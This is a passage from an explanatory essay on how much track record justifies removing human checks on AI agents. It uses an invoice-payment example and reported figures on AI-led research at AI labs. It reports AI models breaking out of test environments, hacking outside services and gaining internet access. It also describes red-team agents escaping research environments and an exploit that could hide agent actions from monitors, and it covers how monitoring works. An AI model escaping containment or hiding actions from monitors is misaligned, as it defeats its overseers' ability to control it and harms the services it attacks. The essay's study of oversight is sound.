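For the last row of the table, suppose someone spends $18 worth of time checking each day's payments before releasing them, and would catch 60 per cent of the failures that could send the whole $300,000 to a fraudster.

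| Step | Loss from one error | Price of a check | Clean runs needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an ordinary invoice | $78 | $2 | 70 | A day |
| Match a large invoice | $800 | $2 | 720 | Under four months |
| Change bank details | $30,000 | $10 | 5,400 | More than 22 years |
| Release a day's payments | $300,000 | $18 | 30,000 | About 120 years |

All four rows assume a catch rate of 60 per cent. The last row requires the company to rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

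If a new model matched large invoices so well that the clerk found no errors for four months, it would be reasonable for the company to move from checking all of them to checking a sample. Allowing for errors the clerk misses raises the number of error-free invoices needed from 720 to 1,200, which takes six months. For ordinary invoices, a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs and loses $78 costs less than a cent a run on average, so the company doesn't need to rule it out.

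No track record can justify removing human checks on the release of payments in the same way. The company would replace the model many times in 120 years, and each replacement would weaken the record. Even 30,000 clean runs would give little evidence of how the agent would handle a fraud that nobody had tried yet.

Reducing the possible loss works faster than waiting for more clean changes. Suppose a new bank account could receive no more than $500 until the supplier confirmed that the money had arrived. The most the company could lose on one bad change would fall from $30,000 to $500, and the number of clean changes needed would fall from 5,400 to 90, which would take four and a half months. This works only if a fraudster can't answer the confirmation request, so the phone number on file would still need protection.

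### AI research as a moving boundary

AI companies use agents to develop their next models, and in 2026 they moved the boundary in both directions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one step below full autonomy, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

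Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the measured areas. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

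METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

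Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

"Leads 26 per cent" and "mainly as assistants" can both be true. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads but doesn't account for how important that work is, and a person still supervises it. The boundary between human and AI work has moved furthest in execution. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September, when it said that people still set its research priorities.

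This creates Bainbridge's problem for researchers too. Anthropic describes a career in which new employees carry out tasks that others have specified, then design their own approach to a given goal, and at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on. Agents are strongest at the tasks new employees start with. If people develop judgement by doing those tasks, Anthropic will need another way to train the researchers who choose its goals.

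Supervision has changed as much as the work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious.

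At that volume, agents complete 30,000 runs in less than two minutes, so reaching that number is easy. But a billion harmless decisions to read a file provide no evidence about how agents will handle a rare and dangerous decision, and agents built on the same model can share a flaw. The count of blocked actions also omits any that the monitor should have blocked but failed to recognise.

OpenAI had to narrow the boundary twice. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then resumed smaller runs but kept the largest on hold to gather more evidence about the models' behaviour (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It said meeting its new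 security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Widening in stages did not prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

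During its 11-day pause in model training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, finding unknown flaws in the software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

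OpenAI was judging its own readiness, and it had a strong interest in restarting. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported this in October.

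The invoice company can test its own limits with less effort. Before it allows larger payments, it can give the agents a copy of the payment software with invented suppliers and instruct them to pay more than a purchase order allows. Someone other than the manager who wants the change should run the test and decide whether the agents passed.
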